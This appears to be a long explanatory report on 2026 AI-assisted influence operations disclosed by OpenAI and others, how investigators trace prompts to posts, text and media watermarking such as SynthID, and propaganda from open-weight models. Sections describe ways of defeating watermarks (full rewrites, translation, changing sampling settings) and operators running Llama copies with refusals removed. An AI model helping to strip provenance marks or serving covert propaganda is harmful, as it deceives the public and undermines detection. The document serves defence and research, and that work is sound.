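Company reports help other investigators recognise an operation, and they are the main public evidence of how far AI-assisted operations spread. Three of the reports OpenAI published in 2026 describe very different results. The February report covers a Russian operation whose tweets drew from 57 to more than 150,000 views. The June report covers two Chinese campaigns that almost nobody noticed, and the October report covers a Russian operation that provoked a member of the European Parliament.

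### Six tweets from one prompt

Rybar ("fisherman") is a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to it and named the operation Fish Food. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish, some of which appeared under Rybar's name. The main user also requested batches of English comments, which appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Four Telegram accounts posted comments from one batch, and two of them quoted the other two as if they were unrelated users.

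The user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

The six tweets came from the same model and prompt, so neither can explain why one got about 2,600 times as many views as another. Follower counts probably explain most of the difference, but they may not explain all of it, because the larger account also got more views per follower (roughly one for every four followers, compared with one for every 15). Its followers may have been more active, or X may have recommended its posts more often.

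AI wrote all six tweets, so the comparison can't show whether using it made any difference. Nobody knows how many views a tweet by one of Rybar's own writers would have got from the same account. The operators may also have posted the tweet they liked best from their biggest account. View counts don't measure whether anyone was persuaded.

These accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models did not write, so it may be possible to make a more useful comparison between the view counts of the two kinds of post on the same account. This would hold the audience roughly constant, although the operators might have saved their own writing for the posts they cared about most.

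Follower counts can also overstate an account's reach. In another case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that was opened in 2014 under a different name, used for three days, and then left silent until mid-2024. An operator had probably taken it over, and its old followers may not have been reading its posts.

Even so, the result fits a view long held by Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and now investigates influence operations at OpenAI. Michigan Public (2024) reported him saying that AI helped operators produce more text and translate it better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. If he is right, a ban on an operation like Fish Food removes the part that is easiest to replace and leaves the audience, which for Rybar was 1.4 million subscribers.

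### Two Chinese campaigns about American technology

The operators described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had no such audience. The first group, which OpenAI named Data Center Bandwagon, probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. It used ChatGPT to write comments and make pictures claiming that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. For example, the operators used a regional newspaper's reporting to request comic strips about the auctions in which a grid operator buys generating capacity. Fake accounts on X posted the results with links to real news stories.

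ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it did write about electricity prices. A model that refused to write about electricity prices would also have to refuse the many Americans who sincerely hold the same opinion about them.

The second group, Tech and Tariffs, generated comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology. The group asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The group's vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

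OpenAI connected this second group to some X accounts that claimed ChatGPT had exposed their personal data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the connection is based on their behavior. Some reposted a message that the banned users had generated. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other, and all the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers. The same operator probably ran both sets, but two clients of one supplier of fake accounts could show similar behavior.

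OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs in Category One on the Breakout Scale. Its report gives no separate rating for Data Center Bandwagon, and news coverage mentions ratings of 1 and 2. The difference hardly matters, because some of the tweets about data centres had about three views, according to OpenAI investigator Albert Zhang in a public discussion that OpenAI (2026) posted. He suspected that the viewers were himself, Nimmo and the operator, who was checking that the post had gone up.

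### When a company investigates its own critics

In June, OpenAI reported on people who secretly opposed data centres, which the company needs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story about the report, pointed out that the company was "not a neutral party" and had not claimed that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition.

Other people were already making that claim. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) described wealthy technology investors blaming China for local opposition with little direct evidence. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, had attributed some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed such rhetoric, and *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) predicted that it would encourage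 more. Within days, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, cited the report as evidence that foreign rivals use deception to hold back American AI.

The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) made a different criticism, that the campaign had used facts that "happen to be true". OpenAI has a good answer to this, and the accuracy of the comments was no reason to leave the accounts alone. Zhang said Xi would be welcome to criticise American data centres under his own name, and that the problem was pretending to be American.

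On the charge of bias, Nimmo told CyberScoop that the debate predated the operation and that there were no signs the operation had affected it. Polling supports his view. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which voters were evenly split on having a data centre built nearby in August 2025 and 71% were opposed in May 2026, a change too large for tweets with three views to have caused.

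OpenAI was less careful in its publicity than its investigators were in their report. The host of the public discussion, a member of the company's global affairs staff, wondered aloud whether propaganda was making Americans "oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures". A listener could easily conclude that propaganda had fooled opponents of data centres, which the report does not show.

The bans are easy to defend because the users hid their identities and connected from a country OpenAI does not serve. The decision to publicise two failed campaigns is harder to assess. Zhang argued that the campaigns showed what Chinese officials wanted, and that similar operations were probably running elsewhere because the Communist Party issues its directives from the top. That is a sensible reason to publish, and it would apply equally to a secret campaign in favour of data centres, but outsiders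 can't tell whether OpenAI has looked as hard for one of those.

OpenAI says the accounts complaining about leaked data made entirely false claims. It may well be right, but it was judging accusations against itself. A customer with a genuine complaint and a new X account could look suspicious to its investigators. When a provider is the target of an operation, it should have somebody independent examine the evidence before publishing its findings.

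### A fake think tank with real employees

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian operation it named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines. Dark Clark worked across Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation but partly to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the evidence pointed to Politology, the Russian organisation that also paid for Claude, though OpenAI did not formally name a culprit.

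The operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They apparently controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark. They recruited local people to interview experts and write reports, and these employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research, so it contained no AI-written text for detection software to find.

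The operation also produced forgeries, using ChatGPT to help invent supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio clips. Antoniuk reports that some of this material appeared online, and that fact-checkers and officials felt obliged to rebut some of the claims. The rebuttals don't show how many people believed those claims.

The widest effect came from a fake email address. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators said they had used it in May to pose as Lima's regional education directorate and tell schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to mention Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had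 reported one such event. A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who said they supported Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

ChatGPT contributed little to most of this. The operators mainly used it to write reports on their work for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them generate campaign content. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda might have caught the forged documents and the scripts, but asking for a summary of last week's work to send to a boss is an ordinary request. The reports were far more useful to investigators, because they described the front organisation and the emails to schools. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were taking a shortcut, as many office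 workers do, and that "it helped get them caught".

This is a strong argument for letting investigators look beyond the text an operation publishes, but an uncomfortable one, because internal reports are among the most confidential things a business gives to a chatbot.

### Seven invented journalists

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles and draft emails offering them to editors under seven false names. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles.

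One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without staff review. The Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. Getting an article past an editor is much better evidence that it is convincing than posting it in an open forum.

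Linvill thought AI had made a real difference here because it helped the operators write English that legitimate outlets would accept. He said an Iranian operation would have struggled more with this a few years ago. Better writing doesn't give a fake account on X any followers, as Fish Food showed, but it may persuade an editor who already has an audience to publish the operators' work.

The evidence for this is still limited. Nobody knows how many of the articles the outlets would have accepted without AI. Operators were also placing articles and hiring unwitting writers before chatbots existed. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled earlier ones and used AI to make some of the work easier.

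The same Iranian group also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. OpenAI thought the group was probably a commercial contractor but could not identify it.

### How investigators connect prompts to posts

An investigator can start from a suspicious post and search the provider's records for the same text, or start from a suspicious user and search the internet for the model's output. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI found exact matches to many of the generated comments. One short match could be a coincidence, since thousands of people might write the same slogan, but coincidence can't plausibly explain six distinctive tweets from one batch appearing on six accounts.

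A match between text in a user's chats and a published article is stronger evidence of a link when the chat came first. In a campaign that OpenAI called Trolling Stone, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, a user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and news sites published it the next day. If the article had been published first, the user might only have pasted in public text.

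Operators sometimes edit the text before they publish it, so investigators also need to look for near matches. No Bell, a Russian operation in Africa, placed an article on a Ghanaian news site with the long dashes removed, apparently to hide its origin. This garbled one sentence but left the rest recognisable.

A match shows where the text came from but not who posted it. OpenAI could not confirm how Fish Food's comments reached the accounts that posted them. The main user might have controlled those accounts, sold the comments to the account owners, or put the comments somewhere for sympathisers to copy.

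Investigators then have to establish that the user was deceiving people. They look at the language of the prompts, the user's time zone and what the user has told the model about themselves. The Data Center Bandwagon operators wrote in Chinese during Beijing office hours, while their accounts on X posed as Americans. Either fact alone could be true of an innocent emigrant. Nimmo said that his team always tests a competing explanation, such as an ordinary person commenting on politics in their own country. He also said that investigators must present their evidence to colleagues and get internal approval. He sometimes abandons a case halfway through because the user has done nothing wrong.

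OpenAI's AI agents now do much of the early searching. Zhang said they work through the data overnight and leave him about five possible cases to review in the morning. According to Nimmo, a broad search for a type of operation used to produce roughly 99% false positives, and agents now remove most of these before a person looks. Neither gave a figure for how often the agents are wrong or how many real operations they discard.

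### What operators' boasts are worth

Operators' reports to their superiors are useful leads but poor evidence, because the operators want to look successful. Dark Clark's operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value".

The claim about Peru is better supported than most, but only part of it is confirmed. Press reports confirm that a school event took place and that a Polish politician reacted to it. They do not by themselves show that the fake email caused the event, which a school could have planned for its own reasons. The Category Five rating depends on that causal link, so it is less certain than the politician's reaction.

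Sales pitches deserve even more suspicion. Fish Food's main user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a bilingual news site about Africa and paid articles in French-language media. Other prompts concerned an election interference team with a network of local agents, and a campaign in Madagascar that might inflame street protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans. The plans may have been carried out in secret, or no client may have bought them.

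A provider should therefore treat a boast as a reason to investigate, but base its rating only on evidence from other sources. The rating will sometimes understate an operation's success, because a private meeting or a payment to a journalist may leave no evidence.

### Why a ban may come after the harm

OpenAI found articles by the invented journalists spanning about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, the month of its report. According to Dark Clark's operators, they emailed Peruvian schools in May, five months before OpenAI announced the bans.

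Part of the delay arises because evidence of an operation tends to emerge after it has begun. An internal report usually describes work already done. A request to polish an article about a war becomes suspicious only when the article appears under a false name, or when the same user turns out to be writing as several people. By then at least one article is public. Investigators also need time to find related accounts, because banning one too early may warn the rest.

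OpenAI could act sooner on weaker evidence, but an Iranian exile who writes under a pseudonym and asks ChatGPT to improve their English would look much like one of the seven invented journalists. Banning such people would be a serious harm to accept in order to stop a few articles.

A ban also leaves the published material in place. The Middle East Monitor took down the false authors' pages, but the Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR reported on them. Telling the editors promptly may limit the harm more than the ban does, at least where an outlet wants to know whom it has published.

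### Do news articles reach more people than fake accounts?

OpenAI says that, of the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed over two and a half years, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The recent cases seem to fit this pattern.

| Operation | How it tried to reach people | Evidence of an audience | Breakout category |
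|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | Fake accounts on X | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Fish Food | Rybar's channels and other large accounts | One tweet with over 150,000 views | 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Fake news pages and Argentine news sites | A few hundred followers per page; no readership figures for the articles | 4 |
| No Bell | Fake news pages and African news sites | About 3,000 followers on the largest page with a published count; no readership figures | 4 |
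| Bogus Bylines | Articles offered to editors | Almost 100 articles; one outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Front organisation, forgeries and fake emails | Press reports, official denials and a politician's reaction | 5 |

But the pattern partly reflects how the scale is defined. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its message, however few people read the article. Trolling Stone therefore ranks above Fish Food, even though its articles on regional websites may have had fewer readers than Fish Food's most popular tweet. OpenAI gave a Category Four rating to the Chinese operation that attacked Cai Xia and placed articles in Latin American media, while acknowledging that it could not measure engagement and that the operators may have paid for publication.

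The claim may still be true. The No Bell operation's articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. His byline appeared on 53 articles, and Nimmo reasonably argued that a piece in a large South African newspaper will reach far more people than a tweet with three views. A proper test of the claim would compare numbers of readers, and the newspapers have those figures.

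### What Google and other providers publish

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on how government-backed hackers and influence operators had used Google's Gemini models. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of the use by influence operators. The operators used Gemini to do research, translate, invent personas, draft messages and find ways to reach more people.

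That breakdown by country is useful because OpenAI's case studies don't show how common each kind of operation is among its users. But Google's report mostly describes what the operators asked for, and doesn't trace individual batches of text to posts and their view counts the way OpenAI did with Fish Food. Google also issues regular bulletins that count the YouTube channels it removed for coordinated influence operations. The bulletins cover what operators published, but readers generally can't connect a removed channel to anything its owners wrote with Gemini.

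Anthropic's reports are closer to OpenAI's, with named cases and Breakout ratings. Several other large providers, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot, do not appear to publish any regular account of influence operations on their models. The lack of reports is not evidence that operators avoid those models. It also makes the companies that do publish look worse by comparison, because every report of misuse they caught produces headlines linking their models to propaganda.

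### What outsiders would need to check these reports

Journalists can check some of OpenAI's work. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the Iranian articles, but reporters identified several of them. *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*, from the broadcaster RFE/RL, looks into Langmoen, one of the invented journalists. Such checks become harder once a platform or publisher removes the material. X suspended the accounts that complained about ChatGPT's handling of data, so readers have little evidence beyond OpenAI's screenshots. Providers should publish archived copies and the exact times of posts when they can do so without exposing real people.

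Archived posts would confirm what an operation published, but not that OpenAI's models wrote it or that the users were in Russia or China. Someone outside the company would have to see prompts and login records to confirm those claims. An inspector bound by confidentiality could check a sample of cases, including some that investigators had dropped. The sample would have to be random, because one chosen by the company would show only that its best cases were sound.

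Outsiders also need totals for whole operations. OpenAI reported finding six of seven tweets from one prompt, but the public has no such figure for an entire operation. A handful of unpopular posts might therefore be all that an operation published or only the part that investigators found. A provider could state how many texts a banned user generated, how many its staff searched for and how many they found. It could also state how many suspected operations it investigated and cleared, by country and by the political side they favoured. This breakdown would help answer the suspicion that OpenAI looks harder for opponents of data centres than for supporters.

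The ratings also need an independent check, because Nimmo invented the scale and OpenAI applies it to cases he investigates. An outside researcher could rate the same evidence without seeing OpenAI's rating. Platforms and publishers would have to supply their own figures for views and readers.

Some evidence, such as the names of the Social Research Center's employees, should stay private even then. The employees apparently did their research in good faith, and being named could expose them to threats or keep them from getting future work. An inspector could confirm that they existed and check what their employer had told them without identifying them to anyone else.

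## Marking generated text: Google's SynthID

OpenAI traced Fish Food's tweets by searching its own records for the same text, which no outsider could have done. A watermark gives outsiders a way to recognise a model's output. The provider's software chooses words in a slightly unusual pattern, and anyone with the right key can look for that pattern in a published text without seeing the provider's records.

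Some detectors use style alone to classify text as AI-generated. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) says these detectors perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag text by non-native speakers more often than text by others. The paper describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini models.

### Green lists and red lists

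A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to mark this choice that is easier to follow than Google's.

Before each choice, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often. The lists depend on the previous token, so no word is always green. If one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the extra score hardly matters, and the model writes that word even if it is red.

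Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If the lists are the same size, a writer who knows nothing about them will choose green tokens about half the time. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green words exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose a text has 200 words and each word is one token. The count expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130 green words, z is 30/7.1, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high.

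Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at 4, which gives about three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. They detected 98.4% of marked texts that were 200 tokens long. Most of the misses were passages where few word choices were likely, for instance when the model was reproducing memorised text.

### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities. SynthID-Text largely avoids this by sampling candidate words from those probabilities and using a tournament to choose among them.

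The software combines the last four tokens with the key to produce a seed. The seed sets up a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every token a 0 or a 1, effectively at random. The software then draws candidates for the next token using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. In the first round, it compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score under the first function, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them using the second function, and so on until one token remains.

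Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was cold and", there are two rounds, and the four candidates are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". The first function gives "grey" a 0 and the other words a 1, so "overcast" and "windy" each beat a "grey". The second function gives "overcast" a 0 and "windy" a 1, so the model writes "windy". If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would change, and "grey" might win.

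Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. That would require about a billion candidates, so in practice software can calculate the result from the probabilities instead of drawing every candidate. To check a text, the detector calculates each token's 30 scores and averages them over the text. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text should average more because high-scoring tokens tended to win.

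When two words compete in each match, a word's chance of winning, averaged over all possible seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. The software also leaves a choice unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the answer, because otherwise it would keep favouring the same continuation. The version Google tested still slightly reduces the variety among different answers, which might slightly hinder an operator who wants 50 versions of one comment.

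### The live test on Gemini

In October 2024 Dathathri and colleagues reported the first large deployment of a text watermark. Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and unmarked answers to others, then compared how often each group clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million answers, it found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, people who compared watermarked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

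Few users rate answers, and those who do may not notice small changes in style. But with so many answers, a serious loss of quality would probably have shown up in the ratings. Watermarking also added negligible computation, so a provider has little reason to reject it over expense or quality.

The live test did not measure how often a detector recognises Gemini's text after people shorten or edit it. In other experiments, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the best existing methods, and a stronger version of it, which reduces text quality, was easier to detect than green lists. These comparisons help in choosing between watermarks, but they don't show how many propaganda posts a platform would catch.

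### What European law requires

Other providers had little incentive to mark generated text as Google does until the EU's AI Act required them to. Under Article 50(2), providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they are AI-generated. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that the act qualifies this duty according to technical feasibility, cost and the limits of each type of content.

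The duty has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had a transition period, and iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date when the technical marking duty starts to apply to all four kinds of content. *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies that use AI must also label content that looks authentic. Influence operators will ignore that requirement, so marks that the provider adds automatically are more useful against them.

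About 190 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the marks to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, which an operator with API access could do in a minute.

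Outsiders have struggled to confirm that these watermarks exist. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude to end a sentence with a random word from a list of four, while varying the digits just before the choice. An active watermark should make those digits sway the choice consistently. The usual version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic said was marked.

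A redesigned test did find a pattern in that model. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no pattern in September but showed a similar one by November, after Anthropic had listed the model as marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, also newly listed, still showed none. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has marked some of its models, but only its own detector could settle the matter. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) argues that, without independent checks, it is rational for users to assume the worst about what a watermark does.

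### Images, audio, video and signed metadata

Google also uses the name SynthID for watermarks that hide a signal in the pixels of an image, the frames of a video or the waveform of a recording. A photograph has much more room for a signal than a sentence does, and the mark is meant to survive even a screenshot (Rijo 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

On 7 October 2026 Google opened its detector for these media to the public. By then, SynthID had marked more than 180 billion items from Google and partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The detector covers four companies' tools, and Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026) reported that Apple's would follow "soon". According to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026),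 the detector bars bulk queries. That makes it more useful to a journalist checking one suspicious picture than to a platform that has to check millions.

Providers can also attach metadata to a file under an open standard called C2PA. The metadata records where the file came from, and the provider signs it with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with a compatible tool can check the signature. Nobody can forge it without the private key, so a valid signature is much stronger evidence than a high score on a statistical test. But signed metadata is much easier to remove than a watermark, because taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can discard it.

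| Method | Where the mark is | What it can survive | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | The choice of words | Copying and light editing | For Claude, organisations Anthropic approves |
| SynthID for other media | Pixels, frames or sound | Compression, cropping and screenshots | Anyone, one item at a time |
| Signed metadata | A note attached to the file | Copying the file unchanged | Anyone with a compatible tool |

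A mark of either kind could have helped a reporter show that the comic strips about American electricity prices came from an AI model, but not that the accounts posting them were Chinese. Many honest campaigners also post AI-generated cartoons. A picture without a mark may still come from an AI model, because some models don't add one.

### Why a text mark catches few propagandists

Most influence operations post short comments, which contain too little evidence to detect a watermark reliably. If a model favours green words as strongly as in the earlier example, where they made up 65% of the text, a 40-word comment would contain 26 green words instead of the 20 expected by chance. Its z would be only 1.9, and about one unmarked comment in 35 would score that high by accident. With the same preference, a text needs about 180 words to reach a z of 4.

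The EU's rules make some allowance for this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold discussed with providers was 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Nearly all of the comments in the bot networks described earlier were probably shorter than that.

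Watermarks are more promising for long articles, such as those the invented Iranian journalists offered to editors, because small changes do little damage to the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an attacker who altered 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way would still leave a z-score of about 6.3, at least in the strictest version of their scheme. Removing the long dashes, as the No Bell operators did, would hardly weaken the mark.

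A full rewrite or translation can remove the watermark because it replaces most of the original word choices. An operator could do this with a downloaded model and remove any watermark that model adds. Delbianco and colleagues consider strong watermarking impossible against someone who keeps adapting their removal method.

Many people who use AI for legitimate purposes will also produce marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate press releases written by people. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an immigrant who writes a comment in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will post fully marked text. If an operator plans a whole campaign with Claude but writes the comments himself, they will carry no mark.

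A platform would therefore be wrong to remove posts because they carry a watermark. Even a label could hurt honest users. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk also cites, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it.

The marks also have no effect unless a platform checks for them. AI providers have the duty to mark text, and each has its own key, so a platform would need access to several detectors. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and news media. The published examples of these organisations do not include social media companies, which have the most posts to check.

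Providers have good reason to restrict access to the detector, because an operator who had it could keep editing a post until the watermark disappeared. Someone who worked out the watermark's pattern could also add it to text the model never wrote, perhaps to make a dissident's genuine letter look AI-generated. But a carefully vetted platform would be much less likely to misuse a detector, and unless platforms can check for the watermark, it will rarely affect what the public sees.

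### Linking accounts through weak signals

A platform can detect a text watermark more reliably by checking many posts together. Suppose it already suspects 50 accounts because they registered on the same day, and each has posted one 40-word comment. If 65% of the words are green, z rises from 1.9 for a single comment to 13.4 for all 2,000 words. Even if the operators' editing has reduced the green share to 55%, z for the group is still about 4.5.

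Ordinary users' comments would score much lower. If one in ten comments on the site came from the same model, a random group of 50 would score about 1.3 on average. A high score would show that the suspicious accounts used the model far more than other people did, which is useful when the accounts claim to belong to unrelated local residents.

The platform has to choose the accounts before it sees their scores, because a search through enough comments can turn up a group that scores highly by chance. It should also count each repeated phrase only once. Otherwise, a slogan that happens to contain many green words would raise the total each of the 50 times it appears, and real supporters repeat slogans as often as fake ones do.

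Even a properly calculated score doesn't prove that one person runs the accounts, because fifty volunteers who all used the same writing assistant could produce the same score. The score is a reason to look for further evidence, for example by sending the comments to the provider, which may still have logs showing who requested them.

A provider could link text directly to a customer by giving each one a different watermark, an approach that *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explores. This would work even for customers whose prompts the provider doesn't keep, but it would threaten the anonymity of honest critics, much as identity checks do. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user, and that is the better choice. Investigators can already match posts to accounts where logs exist, so individual marks would mainly expose people whose text the provider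 had promised not to store.

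## Propaganda made on a laptop with open-weight models

Nearly all the safeguards described so far work only while an operator uses a provider's service. An operator who downloads an open-weight model has no account that a provider could close, and no company sees the prompts. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested how much of an operation such a model could handle. He had small models write political replies in the voices of invented people and used another local model to grade the replies. He ran everything on a laptop, which he describes as powerful in his summary for King's College London, *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025).

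### Eight personas and 11,520 replies

Olejnik compared Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral Small and Gemini Nano, a model that Google builds into Chrome. He gave each model eight personas, defined by a few details such as far-right views, a sarcastic tone and an instruction to disagree. The topics came from 180 threads on r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich researchers had posted their bots' comments. Each persona answered the original post in every thread, and separately argued with the comment that had changed the poster's mind.

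Qwen3 then scored each reply from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance. The median score was between 4.1 and 4.3, and depended much more on the persona than on the model. The far-left and far-right personas also became more extreme when they argued with another commenter. Depending on the model, Qwen3 rated 69% to 85% of those replies as strongly ideological, compared with 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post.

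None of the models refused any request. This doesn't show that they are less guarded than hosted models, because Olejnik tested no hosted models for comparison, and he asked for opinionated replies to ordinary debates, which many hosted models would also write.

The scores may be unreliable because Qwen3 wrote a quarter of the replies it marked, and no person checked its judgement. The models were also bad at keeping to the requested length. Olejnik asked for about 300 characters, and at most a quarter of any model's answers to the original posts came within 20% of that. He posted nothing online and didn't measure persuasion, although Hackenburg and colleagues had already trained a small open-weight model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. His experiment shows that a laptop can keep producing replies in a consistent voice, but an operator would still need accounts to post them from and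 people to read them.

Olejnik suggests that the bots could be detected because their opinions and rhetoric hardly vary from one conversation to the next. But he did not compare them with human accounts, and a committed campaigner can be just as predictable. His advice to trace the infrastructure is more promising. He points out that an operator can replace a model in an afternoon but tends to keep the same servers, proxies and scheduling software.

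### CopyCop's private servers

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the best-documented operator to run its own models. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, describes how the network used generative AI to rewrite real news articles with a political slant. CopyCop reportedly relied on OpenAI's models at first. By September 2025 it was very likely using its own copies of Meta's Llama 3 with the refusals removed, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

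The evidence for the private servers is fairly strong. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed French television a script that called software for running models locally. A web address linked to him had hosted a login page for similar software. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, reportedly helped pay for the servers.

CopyCop's reasons for moving are less clear, but the slant of Western models seems to have bothered Dougan, whether or not he also feared a ban. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, he complained that there were no good models for amplifying Russian news and said Russians needed to train models without Western bias. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on.

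The new models' stray comments ended up in published articles. One article ended with the model's note that it had kept the tone objective, and another included a comment that the text it had received was unclear. Recorded Future thinks that removing the models' refusals may have made them worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but the Bad Grammar operators published similar comments from OpenAI's models, so both groups may simply have failed to proofread.

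After the change, CopyCop set up at least 200 new sites between March and September 2025, including some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages it had never used before. The rewritten news mostly serves to make these sites look genuine. The stories that attract attention are forgeries, such as deepfake videos of supposed whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers spread them. Blocking CopyCop's access to a hosted model would have made the rewritten news harder to produce, but it would not have stopped the forgeries or the influencers.

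### What the GoLaxy documents show

GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, looks like a second example of displacement, but the evidence is much weaker. It comes from leaked internal papers that two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Benson, published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The papers run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

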